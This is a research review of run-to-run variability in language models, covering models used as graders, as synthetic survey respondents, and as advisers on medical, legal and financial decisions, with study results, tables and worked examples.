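Many studies use a model to grade essays, summaries or the answers of other models. These grades also become data for a later comparison, and a model may grade the same text differently from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each grade the same material three times. The table shows the agreement between runs for two of the tasks, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.

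| Grader | Is the summary accurate? | Which chatbot did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On the summaries, a majority vote over the three runs agreed with people 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more often than a single run did. With random sampling turned off, accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, which is no more than the normal variation between runs. This is weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning off sampling hurts performance.

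Newer models still grade the same answers inconsistently. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, asked GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 maths and programming prompts at temperature zero. Running the same configuration again moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but changed the winner, or whether there was one, on 21.2% of the prompts. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 56 results moving towards one model and 49 towards the other between the first two runs.

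Asking for a verdict without reasoning reduced these changes to 5.6%. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the grader became more consistent partly by distinguishing less between the answers. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, 38.3% of the results changed, although the overall score moved by only 0.18 points.

Other recent results vary with the task. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of whether models can list facts correctly, the grader gave 86% to 90% of answers the same score in all five runs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three gradings of the same output matched 68.6% of the time. The scores were meant to identify the best of eight attempts to reproduce a table, but the top-scoring attempts were the same in all three gradings for only 16 of 39 tables.

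A stable overall score is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but may not settle a close ranking. In Yorke's three identical runs, which used a public leaderboard's scoring method, the same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of models for public-sector work, also found that the uncertainty from repeated grading was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

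Repeated grading can't remove a bias that the grader shows every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes essay graders that scored consistently but were each biased in their own direction. If a grader were equally harsh on every essay, researchers could correct the scores by adding the same number of points to each. This kind of correction reduced the error but did not eliminate it, which suggests that some essays were marked down more than others. If those essays come mostly from one group of pupils, the error will look like a difference between the groups.

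### What researchers should report

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the models, prompts, settings and hypotheses before the analysis, and afterwards disclose every configuration they tried. Researchers can still do some experimenting by developing the prompt on a separate set of texts, settling on a final version, and then running the main analysis on texts they didn't use to choose it.

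Researchers should also report results from more than one configuration. Baumann and colleagues suggest a multiverse analysis, which reports the estimates from all reasonable configurations. Card doubts that anyone could list them all, or afford to run them. Yorke's advice is more modest and easier to follow. She recommends choosing a few plausible alternatives in advance, running each at least twice, and reporting how much both the overall score and the individual results change. Each alternative needs its own repeat because the share of results that changed on a rerun ranged from 2% to 21% in her experiment.

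When a study ends in a regression, the coefficient and confidence interval from each configuration are the most useful results to report. Agreement between labels isn't enough because, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out, a few changed labels on influential cases can move the estimate. If most configurations give a positive effect and one gives a negative effect, the researcher should read the texts they labeled differently to find out why. Taking a majority vote among the configurations would be misleading because models often make the same errors.

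Other researchers also need the materials to check the result. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask researchers to share their code, prompts, category definitions, training data and any models they trained. They would count a replication as successful if it produced the same distribution of results, even when individual labels differed. That is a sensible standard for models that give different answers from run to run, as long as the original study reported a distribution.

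## Can a model stand in for human survey respondents?

The answers a model gives in place of a survey respondent are harder to check than the labels it gives to speeches. A person can check a label by reading the speech, but nobody knows what the respondent would have said without asking them.

A synthetic respondent is a model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would. Researchers might describe a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who has a college degree and votes Republican, then ask the model how much confidence she has in banks. They repeat this with hundreds of descriptions, often taken from the participants in a real survey, and analyse the answers as if people had given them.

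### Why researchers hoped it would work

Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they might learn which opinions tend to go together. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 and data from the 2016 American National Election Studies. They gave the model all but one of a person's recorded traits and answers, such as age, church attendance and party, and asked it to fill in the missing one. Variables that were closely linked among real voters were generally also closely linked in the synthetic data.

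If models could reliably stand in for survey respondents, researchers could try out a study in an afternoon or learn about people who rarely answer surveys. Companies including Ipsos, Toluna and Qualtrics already market synthetic respondents. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) raised early doubts. They had ChatGPT answer as different people and found that its average answers could match those in human surveys, but the answers varied too little and the relationships between variables differed from those in the human data.

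### The result depends on the configuration

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated the election study with 500 of the original respondents and 66 configurations that differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt style and the amount of information about each person. Cummins measured how strongly each pair of variables was associated in the human data and in the synthetic data, then correlated the two sets of results. The correlation was 0.72 for GPT-3's original answers. Across the new configurations, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

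Those figures cover only 53 of the 66 configurations, because some models refused to guess a person's race, gender or age. A few of the 53 produced very few complete sets of answers, but the range was still 0.23 to 0.78 among those with at least 100. Not all of this variation is design sensitivity in the strict sense, since the configurations used four different models and half of them left out the person's political views. Still, a researcher could have defended any of these configurations, and their conclusion about synthetic respondents would have depended heavily on which one they chose.

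In a second experiment, Cummins used 252 configurations to simulate 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the configurations. GPT-3.5 came closest, with 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but the same prompt gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Random sampling can't explain the whole range, because configurations with a temperature of zero also produced that range.

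The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The typical error of the synthetic correlations was only slightly larger, at 0.26. The human data therefore can't show which configurations are accurate, but correlations of −0.40 and 0.78 for the same 85 people can't both be right.

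### Right averages, wrong relationships

A configuration can match the average answer to every question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Suppose 100 people and two synthetic samples answer the same two yes-or-no questions.

| Answers to the two questions | People | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Yes, no | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| No, yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
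| No, no | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Correlation | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

In all three columns, 50% say yes to each question. Sample A could come from a model that turns each description into a type, such as a conscientious employee, and answers every question as that type would. Sample B could come from a model that answers each question in a separate session. Someone who lost money in a bank failure may distrust both banks and insurers, but if the description doesn't mention the loss, nothing connects the two synthetic answers.

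Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found mostly the first kind of error. They used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees had rated 68 statements about workplace change, engagement and performance. Each of 37 models answered as 100 of these employees, given 11 facts about each one, such as age, role and sector. The models usually got the direction of relationships right but made them too strong. For example, the indirect effect of attitudes on performance, through engagement, was 0.16 among the employees and 0.42 for the median model.

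The models also produced relationships that did not appear in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven other chains of this kind. None was significant among the employees, but four were significant in the models' pooled answers. Pooling so many answers makes even tiny effects significant, but two of the seven were still significant in a typical single model's answers.

### Repeatable answers that differ from people's

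Most of these synthetic respondents gave very repeatable answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 31 models the same 30 descriptions 20 times each. They measured repeatability as the share of variance that comes from differences between respondents rather than between runs. The median was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people who answer twice.

They also scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers matched the survey in their distribution, correlations, internal consistency, group differences and the effect through engagement. Four models show how far the two measures can diverge:

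| Model | Repeatability | Similarity to people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.60 | 0.78 |

These are extreme cases, so they don't show that steadier models are generally less like people. But a researcher who used repeatability to choose among the 31 models could have picked Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest similarity score.

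The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89, and a statistical program that imitated the answers of the other 163 employees scored 0.82. The program had the advantage of using real answers to the same questions, so the comparison matters most to researchers who already have some human data. They may gain little from adding a language model.

High repeatability can be a fault in a synthetic sample. A short description leaves out most of what makes people differ, so real people who fit the same description often disagree. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The most common answer among people with the same demographics matched only 59% of individuals' answers. Two Claude models gave the same answer on a second run 97% to 99%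 of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer for a description would make a 59% majority look unanimous.

Averaging can make this worse. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models for each employee, similarity fell to 0.56, below that of any single model, because the average lost much of the variation between people. A better remedy is to ask the model for the probability of each answer. In Chen and colleagues' test, this brought the overall distribution of American answers much closer to the real one. But on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies in this format were unusable.

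The same contrast appears in surveys of experts. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had seven older models simulate annual surveys of staff who monitor computer networks for attacks. Repeated runs of one model gave nearly the same percentages. Different models differed more from each other, and the models differed most from the real staff. The models' answers also did not follow the changes in the real surveys between 2017 and 2025.

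The results of their other tests are less clear. When models played six individual experts, repeated runs agreed only partly, and six people are too few to say much about accuracy. In a simulation of an earlier study with 20 participants, the models' answers resembled one another and, by one measure, the participants' answers. A measure that gives more weight to rare answers showed large differences, but each of the 20 participants accounts for 5 percentage points.

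### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models exaggerate the link between identity and opinion. They calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait explains:

share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 stereotyped more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When the models gave probabilities, Sonnet's median excess over the human share was about 10 percentage points on both surveys, compared with 6 for Haiku. Llama 3.3 70B also exaggerated more than Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison covers only four models, none of them among the current leaders, so it is better evidence that greater capability doesn't prevent stereotyping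 than that it always increases it.

Part of the exaggeration may arise because the model's answers vary too little within groups. Suppose the variation is 5 between groups and 95 within them, so the trait explains 5% of the total. If a model gets every group average right but reduces the variation within groups to 15, the trait explains 25%. This may help explain why Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found much less exaggeration when they looked at averages. Describing an employee as a manager rather than a non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Their survey also covered a different topic, work rather than politics or values.

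A model that gives only the most likely answer can also exaggerate differences between groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the model's answers would show 100% and 0%. In one World Values Survey question, about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points among human respondents and by 74 in Sonnet's answers. A campaign that relied on the synthetic sample would tailor its message by education level, even though these groups barely differ on the question.

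Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, tested "digital twins", synthetic respondents modelled on particular people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A model that gives the typical answer for each description would produce both errors.

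Pew Research Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is*). Better models might not change that, because Pew also considers asking real people a core point of polling.

### Where synthetic answers help

Synthetic respondents seem better at predicting the results of experiments. Cummins cites work by Hewitt and colleagues (2025), who used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments with 476 effects. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. An experiment compares two groups, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. However, the predicted effects were too large. A high correlation doesn't rule that out, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

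Simulated respondents may also help researchers choose questions for a new survey. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions before the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. They based 1,271 synthetic respondents on people who had taken part in 2025, and gave the model each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier questions.

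The predicted ranking of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods. A researcher could use such a ranking to spot questions that nearly everyone would answer at one end of the scale. The predicted percentages were much less reliable, and the distribution of answers differed significantly from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of synthetic responses gave walking frequency as a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

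Bafna and colleagues also report that the model predicted which questions would separate city from county residents (a correlation of 0.88) and Black from white residents (0.68). But the ranking runs from questions on which one group scores much higher to those on which the other does, so a model can do well by predicting which group will score higher, even if it misjudges the size of the gap. When they ranked the questions by the size of the gap alone, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county and −0.05 for race. The simulation therefore could not show which questions would divide Black and white residents most. It also failed to predict which questions would produce varied answers or divide conservatives from liberals, although real differences between the two political groups were small.

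Other researchers combine human and model answers. People answer part of the survey, a model answers a larger part, and the researchers use the human answers to correct the model's errors. Even a biased model can make the estimate more precise if its answers carry some information about what people would say.

### What a researcher must show first

Researchers should decide in advance which quantity they need and test the model on it, because success on one quantity is weak evidence of success on another. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full descriptions performed best in Cummins's election study, but it did worse than about three-quarters of configurations at reproducing the correlation between the two questionnaires.

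They should then choose the configuration using one part of the human data and test it on the rest. When Cummins tried this with the 85 people, the configuration that did best on the first half was off by 0.003 there and by 0.38 on the second half. With the 500 voters, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The chosen configuration should also beat a simple alternative, such as the most common answer among people with the same demographics. In Chen and colleagues' test, no model beat that alternative at predicting individual answers, and on the World Values Survey all four did much worse.

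| Use | Is it reasonable now? | What to show first |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out a questionnaire or generating hypotheses | Yes, if people provide the final data | That the replies are usable |
| Ranking draft questions by average answer | Yes, as a first screening | A correct ranking of past questions from a similar survey |
| Predicting the direction of an experiment's effect | Yes, as a forecast | Accuracy on similar experiments the model could not have memorised |
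| Estimating percentages, group gaps or correlations | Only in combination with human answers | The size of the error in a random human sample |
| Predicting what one person thinks | No | Better accuracy than a demographic lookup |

These requirements are hardest to meet for groups that rarely answer surveys, where synthetic respondents would be most valuable. A model that is accurate for American voters may not be accurate for refugees or people in prison, so researchers would need to test it against real answers from those groups. If they can collect enough real answers, they may no longer need the synthetic ones.

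## How stable is the advice that models give for decisions?

A survey researcher can average hundreds of synthetic answers, but a doctor or lawyer who asks a model for advice usually reads only one, so they won't know if the next run would have recommended the opposite. Models often reverse their recommendations between runs on close questions, though some are much more consistent than others.

### Medical advice

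In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short hospital cases on which doctors are known to differ. In one, a man with heart failure has a haemoglobin level just under the usual threshold for a blood transfusion, but the extra fluid could strain his heart. They gave each case to each of six models five times, in a new session each time.

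| Decision | Majority answers of the six models | Models unanimous over five runs | Models split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the transfusion? | 4 yes, 2 no | 2 | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer? | 3 yes, 3 no | 2 | 2 |
| Discharge a patient despite a slightly worse kidney test? | 3 yes, 3 no | 4 | 0 |
| Give a temporary blood thinner around a procedure? | 1 yes, 5 no | 4 | 2 |

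Landon and colleagues describe the 3–2 splits as models changing their recommendation up to 40% of the time. A 3–2 split is the most even one possible for five yes-or-no answers. If a model favours one option in 60% of runs, two doctors who each ask once will get conflicting advice 48% of the time. The models were not choosing at random, though, because half of the 24 sets of five runs were unanimous, and fair coin flips would have produced only one or two unanimous sets.

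The discharge case shows that a model's advice can be consistent without being reliable. Two models recommended discharge in all five runs, and two others advised against it in all five. One of the latter, Gemini 2.0 Flash, consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. No model pointed out that any of the four decisions was uncertain.

These were brief, invented cases. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used 107 real cases of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancer from a South Korean hospital. The hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to agree on a treatment, had already decided each case. Four models chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests, four times per case.

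| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | First answer matched the board | Average match over four runs | Modal answer matched the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 67.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 68.2% | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% |

Judged by first answers, the steadiest model agreed with the specialists less often than the least steady one, 67.3% against 72.9%. That ranking was an accident of the first run, which was Gemini's worst and GPT-4o's best. Over all four runs Gemini came out ahead. (The last column leaves out 5 to 10 cases per model in which no answer was most common.)

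The match rates are less impressive than they look, because the board chose chemotherapy in 72% of cases. Always recommending chemotherapy would have matched the board about as often as Gemini did on average. The models' advice did reflect some differences between patients, since kappa with the board reached 0.43, but they were much worse at identifying candidates for surgery than for chemotherapy. The scoring was also strict in that it counted advice to give chemotherapy followed by surgery as disagreement when the board chose immediate surgery, although both plans included an operation.

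A newer model's advice still varied when it was given treatment guidelines. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Thinking three sets of guidelines and the records of 30 patients who had had cancer surgery. They ran each combination of patient and guideline on three different days. All three runs agreed in 61 of the 90 combinations, or 68%.

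Most research on this kind of advice would have missed the variation because it didn't repeat queries. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies and found only nine that did. In one of them, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses about breast cancer patients were fully consistent. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent on every head and neck case. This is weak evidence that Claude is more consistent in general, because the two studies covered different cancers and a later Claude model was among the less consistent ones in Jo and colleagues' test. Only four of the 31 studies separated clinically important disagreements from minor ones.

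### Legal advice

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts into short questions about which party should win. They chose only cases with one dissenting judge. They changed the names and had a model summarise the best arguments for both sides with equal strength, then asked three models each question 20 times at temperature zero.

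Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which runs only at a temperature of 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

A question counts as unstable here if even one of the 20 answers differs, so these rates overstate how often two lawyers who each asked once would get conflicting answers. The questions were also much more evenly balanced than most that lawyers ask. The three main models agreed with the court on 46% to 54% of their answers, about the same as guessing.

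Models answer easier legal questions much more consistently. *Same Question, Different Answers*, a December 2025 article in the *National Law Review* with the same title as the Maryland experiment on paraphrases, reports 1,000 runs per task on four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Answers to multiple-choice questions of the kind used in bar exams were 97% to 100% consistent. When the models applied the law to a new set of facts, their answers were 62% to 92% consistent for simpler tasks and 17% to 61% for complex ones. On complex research tasks, which required finding and citing authorities, no model reached 26% consistency.

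An answer counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so the outcomes alone probably matched more often than these percentages. The study also seems to have used few tasks. If each of the 12,000 tests was one run, there were only 12 combinations of model and task, and a different set of tasks could give quite different percentages.

Tests of 2026 models cover narrower legal work. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded 15 Thai bar exam answers three times at temperature zero. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had models match corresponding parts of different formal versions of the same law. Over five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent on all three provisions, while GPT-5.4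 was inconsistent on the most complex one, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Newer models can be very consistent on well-defined legal tasks, but these tasks differ from advising a client whether to sue.

Repeating one question also doesn't show how the answer depends on the way the lawyer asks it. American judges have started consulting models about the ordinary meaning of words, such as "landscaping" in an insurance policy. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025) found that changing the question format could lead a model to a very different interpretation. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

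### Financial analysis

The largest experiment is in finance, but it provides little evidence about advice because the models mostly analysed financial texts. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, collected 3.4 million outputs from three older OpenAI models, with 50 runs per task.

When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judged whether a sentence was about the future, they gave the same label in all 50 runs for over 92% of sentences. Sorting the US central bank's statements into five categories was less consistent, with a kappa of 0.86 to 0.91. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o nearly always gave the same answer across runs on whether a company's earnings would rise or fall. Their estimates of the amount differed between runs by an average of 2% for GPT-4o, 6% for GPT-4o mini and 10% for GPT-3.5.

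Differences of 2% are harmless to someone who only wants to know whether profits are growing, but they can reverse a decision when the estimate is close to a threshold. For example, if an investor buys whenever forecast earnings exceed $5.00 a share, and the model's estimates range from $4.95 to $5.05, whether they buy depends on which estimate they get.

Wang and Wang also simulated regressions that used the length of a model's summaries as a variable, and 97% of the conclusions about significance were correct. But the simulation treated one run as the truth, so it could measure only the harm from run-to-run noise. Alex Kim, by contrast, concludes that in financial economics research, measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance.

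Neither study included questions a saver might ask, such as whether to sell a falling stock or pay off a mortgage early. The incoherent stock forecasts and prices described earlier are closer to that kind of advice.

### A close call or a mistake?

Suppose a model recommends surgery for a patient in six of ten runs and chemotherapy in the other four. If specialists would be just as divided, the split is useful information, and the mistake is showing the patient only one answer. If nearly every specialist would operate, the four recommendations for chemotherapy are mistakes.

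How much the variation costs depends on how much worse the worse option is:

average loss = share of runs that recommend the worse option × difference in outcome

A model that gives much more stable advice can still do more harm. If two treatments succeed in 70% and 69% of patients, a model that picks between them at random lowers the success rate by half a percentage point compared with always recommending the better one. If they succeed in 90% and 60%, a model that recommends the worse one in only 5% of runs lowers it by 1.5 points, three times as much.

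Much of the observed variation seems to come from close calls. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed competing interests differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 gave stable answers in 92% of repeats, and on several of the questions where it varied, it alternated between the experts' consensus and the view of the one expert who disagreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measures this more directly with Jev, a specialised model that gives a probability with each verdict. When Jev graded exam answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed, all on answers to which it gave an average probability between 40% and 60%.

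The cancer studies support the same conclusion, but less firmly. In 17 of Jo and colleagues' 107 cases, the first answers of all four models differed from the board's decision. None of these 17 was among the 31 cases in which the tumour was clearly inoperable. Such disagreements were more common when the board had little confidence, but there were only seven low-confidence cases. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that the model and the board tended to depart from the guidelines for the same patients. Both followed the German guidelines in 17 of 30 cases, but since each followed them in 21, about 15 would be expected by chance alone.

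It is much less safe to infer the reverse, that a question is clear-cut because a model answers it consistently. Models can be consistent on questions that divide experts. In Wang and Wang's experiment, experts had labelled the tone of financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. On sentences where the experts disagreed, the models still gave their usual label in 97% to 98% of runs. A user who ran a model five times to check whether one of these sentences was ambiguous would usually conclude that it was not.

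A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of labelling contracts, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 21 of 30 items right in all 12 responses, which covered four ways of presenting the task. The paper counts these items separately from those on which a model repeats the same wrong label, which is a sensible practice for anyone testing a model on cases with known answers.

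### Are doctors and judges any steadier?

Professionals often disagree. Jo and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialist teams reached different conclusions about whether the same pancreatic tumours were operable. In Krollmann and colleagues' study, the human tumour board followed the German guidelines in 70% of cases, as often as the model's majority vote did. A departure from the guidelines is not necessarily a mistake, since a board may know that a patient is too frail for the standard treatment.

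Judges also differ from one another. The *National Law Review* article quotes a study by Anderson, Kling and Stith, which found that the average sentences of two typical US federal judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. Because these are averages over many cases, the gap is a persistent difference between judges and doesn't measure how much one judge would vary if the same case came back.

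Agreement among different people should be compared with agreement among different models. Wang and Wang instead compare the labels of several people with repeated runs of one model, which undermines their evidence for the popular claim that models are more consistent than human experts. The models in their experiment differed noticeably in how often they called a text positive. In Landon and colleagues' hospital cases, six models split evenly on two of the four decisions.

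To find out whether a model is more consistent than a doctor, researchers would have to show the same doctor the same case twice. Doctors remember patients, so the researchers would need to disguise the case or wait for months, whereas a model starts each session afresh. None of the studies above retested professionals on the same case, so they can't show whether professionals reverse themselves more or less often than models do.

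People and models may also vary for different reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic description of the defendant did not, whereas the judges were swayed by sympathy. Posner doubts that complete consistency in applying rules is a virtue, arguing that law students also apply rules rigidly and nobody wants them as judges (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

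A model's answers vary partly at random, but they also shift in regular ways with the wording, the order of the options and the user's objections. The *National Law Review* article therefore oversimplifies when it describes human inconsistency as following identifiable patterns, such as a judge's politics, and a model's as random noise. The random variation does raise its own problem, because a lawyer can ask for a different judge if there is evidence of bias but has no such remedy for an unlucky run of the model.

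### Fairness and accountability

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge who had settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin. If a model names each party as the winner in half of its runs, its answer is much like a coin toss, but it comes with several paragraphs of supporting legal reasoning.

That reasoning makes the decision harder to challenge. A judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can examine them. A model can produce equally good reasons for the opposite result, so its reasons don't explain why one applicant lost and the next one won. Jo and colleagues found that the models' explanations were fluent and clinically phrased whether or not the recommendation was right, and they advise doctors to check each stated fact against the patient's records instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

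Making the model perfectly repeatable would stop its advice from varying by chance but create a different problem. Suppose 10,000 patients face the same close decision. If they see many different doctors, some will get each treatment, and the hospitals may eventually learn which works better. If every doctor consults one model that always gives the same answer, all 10,000 get the same treatment. If that answer rests on an error, like Gemini's about kidney injury, the error affects all of them. A model that varies from run to run would limit the harm to some of the patients, but it would assign treatments by chance rather than for a reason.

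When answers vary, people who can ask a model the same question several times can also choose the answer that suits them. If a model supports an insurer's refusal to pay in only 30% of runs, five attempts give the insurer an 83% chance of at least one supportive answer. A claimant who sees only that answer can't tell how many others there were. An organisation that uses a model for such decisions should therefore fix the number of runs and the rule for combining them in advance, and keep every response.

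Keeping a usable record is difficult with consumer chatbots. Jo and colleagues could not see the settings, and ChatGPT routed their prompts to a faster or slower version of GPT-5.2 without showing which. They conclude that nobody can reproduce their outputs exactly. For clinical use, they call for a fixed model version, a new validation whenever it changes, and a treating team that reviews every recommendation and remains accountable. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman raise similar concerns about judges who consult models, and argue that a better interface could make the judges' experiments easier to inspect and repeat. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial work, shows that a usable record is possible, since it was published with the traces of 480 runs and the details needed to repeat them.

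### When one answer feeds the next

Models increasingly work through a series of steps, such as reading an insurance claim, extracting the dates, finding the relevant clause and deciding whether to pay. If each step has a probability r of coming out the same when the process is repeated, and the steps are independent, then

probability that all n steps come out the same = rⁿ

If each step has a 95% chance of coming out the same when repeated (r = 0.95), all the steps in a ten-step process will match in about 60% of repeats, and in a twenty-step process in only 36%. For all ten steps to match in 95% of repeats, each step would have to be 99.5% repeatable.

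Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose each of the ten steps is 95% repeatable. If one ambiguous claim in twenty changes the result of every step and the other nineteen change none, all ten steps come out the same 95% of the time. At the other extreme, if no repeat ever changes more than one step, the figure is 50%. The 60% is therefore an illustration, and a developer who wants to know the real rate has to repeat the whole process.

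Two runs can differ in a step and still reach the same decision. For example, they can extract a date in different formats and still agree that the claim is valid. If two runs take identical steps 60% of the time and reach the same decision in half of the remaining cases, they will agree on the decision 80% of the time.

Seeing its own earlier answers can also make a model's later decisions less stable. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) gave models decision problems in Korean and then fed their previous answers back to them. Newer models reversed their decisions 38.5% of the time. The rate fell to 6.9% when the prompt required the models to sort the information into facts, assumptions, and emotional or value-laden signals, and carried that list forward. Lee and Park note that this made the decisions more consistent, but not necessarily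 better.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that different models turn the same financial text into substantially different numbers, and it predicts that such variation will compound as models take on more of the research process. In the legal tests, consistency fell sharply when a task had more and longer parts, which fits this prediction. The *National Law Review* article recommends breaking long questions into short ones. The main benefit is that a lawyer can check each answer before going on to the next question. Splitting the question will not help much if the user combines the answers without checking them, because five answers that are each 90% repeatable will all come out the same only 59% of the time.

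### Which decisions can tolerate instability?

Konzmann and colleagues sort uses of language models in cancer care by clinical risk. They support early use for summaries and paperwork, and see a role in routine treatment decisions if clinicians review the output. For rare cancers and other complex cases, they advise against using models, even as advisers, without substantial human oversight.

Risk is a good first test, but two equally risky decisions can differ in whether someone can reverse the result or check the answer beforehand. The table applies all three tests to some typical uses.

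| Use | Stakes | Reversible? | Checkable in advance? | Tolerance for instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a patient's file for a meeting | Low to moderate | Yes | Yes, against the file | High |
| Finding court decisions for a legal brief | Moderate | Until the lawyer files it | Yes, by reading them | High, if the lawyer reads them all |
| Screening loan applications | High for the applicant | Often, on appeal | Partly | Low |
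| Recommending standard treatment for a common cancer | High | Partly | Yes, against the guideline | Low without a clinician's review |
| Choosing between surgery and chemotherapy in a borderline case | High | Often not | No | Very low |

Legal research was the least consistent task in the *National Law Review* tests, but inconsistent answers do fairly little harm there because a lawyer can look up every case the model cites and discard the irrelevant or invented ones. Checking the cited cases will not reveal an important one that the model left out, but a second run might, so the variation can even be useful.

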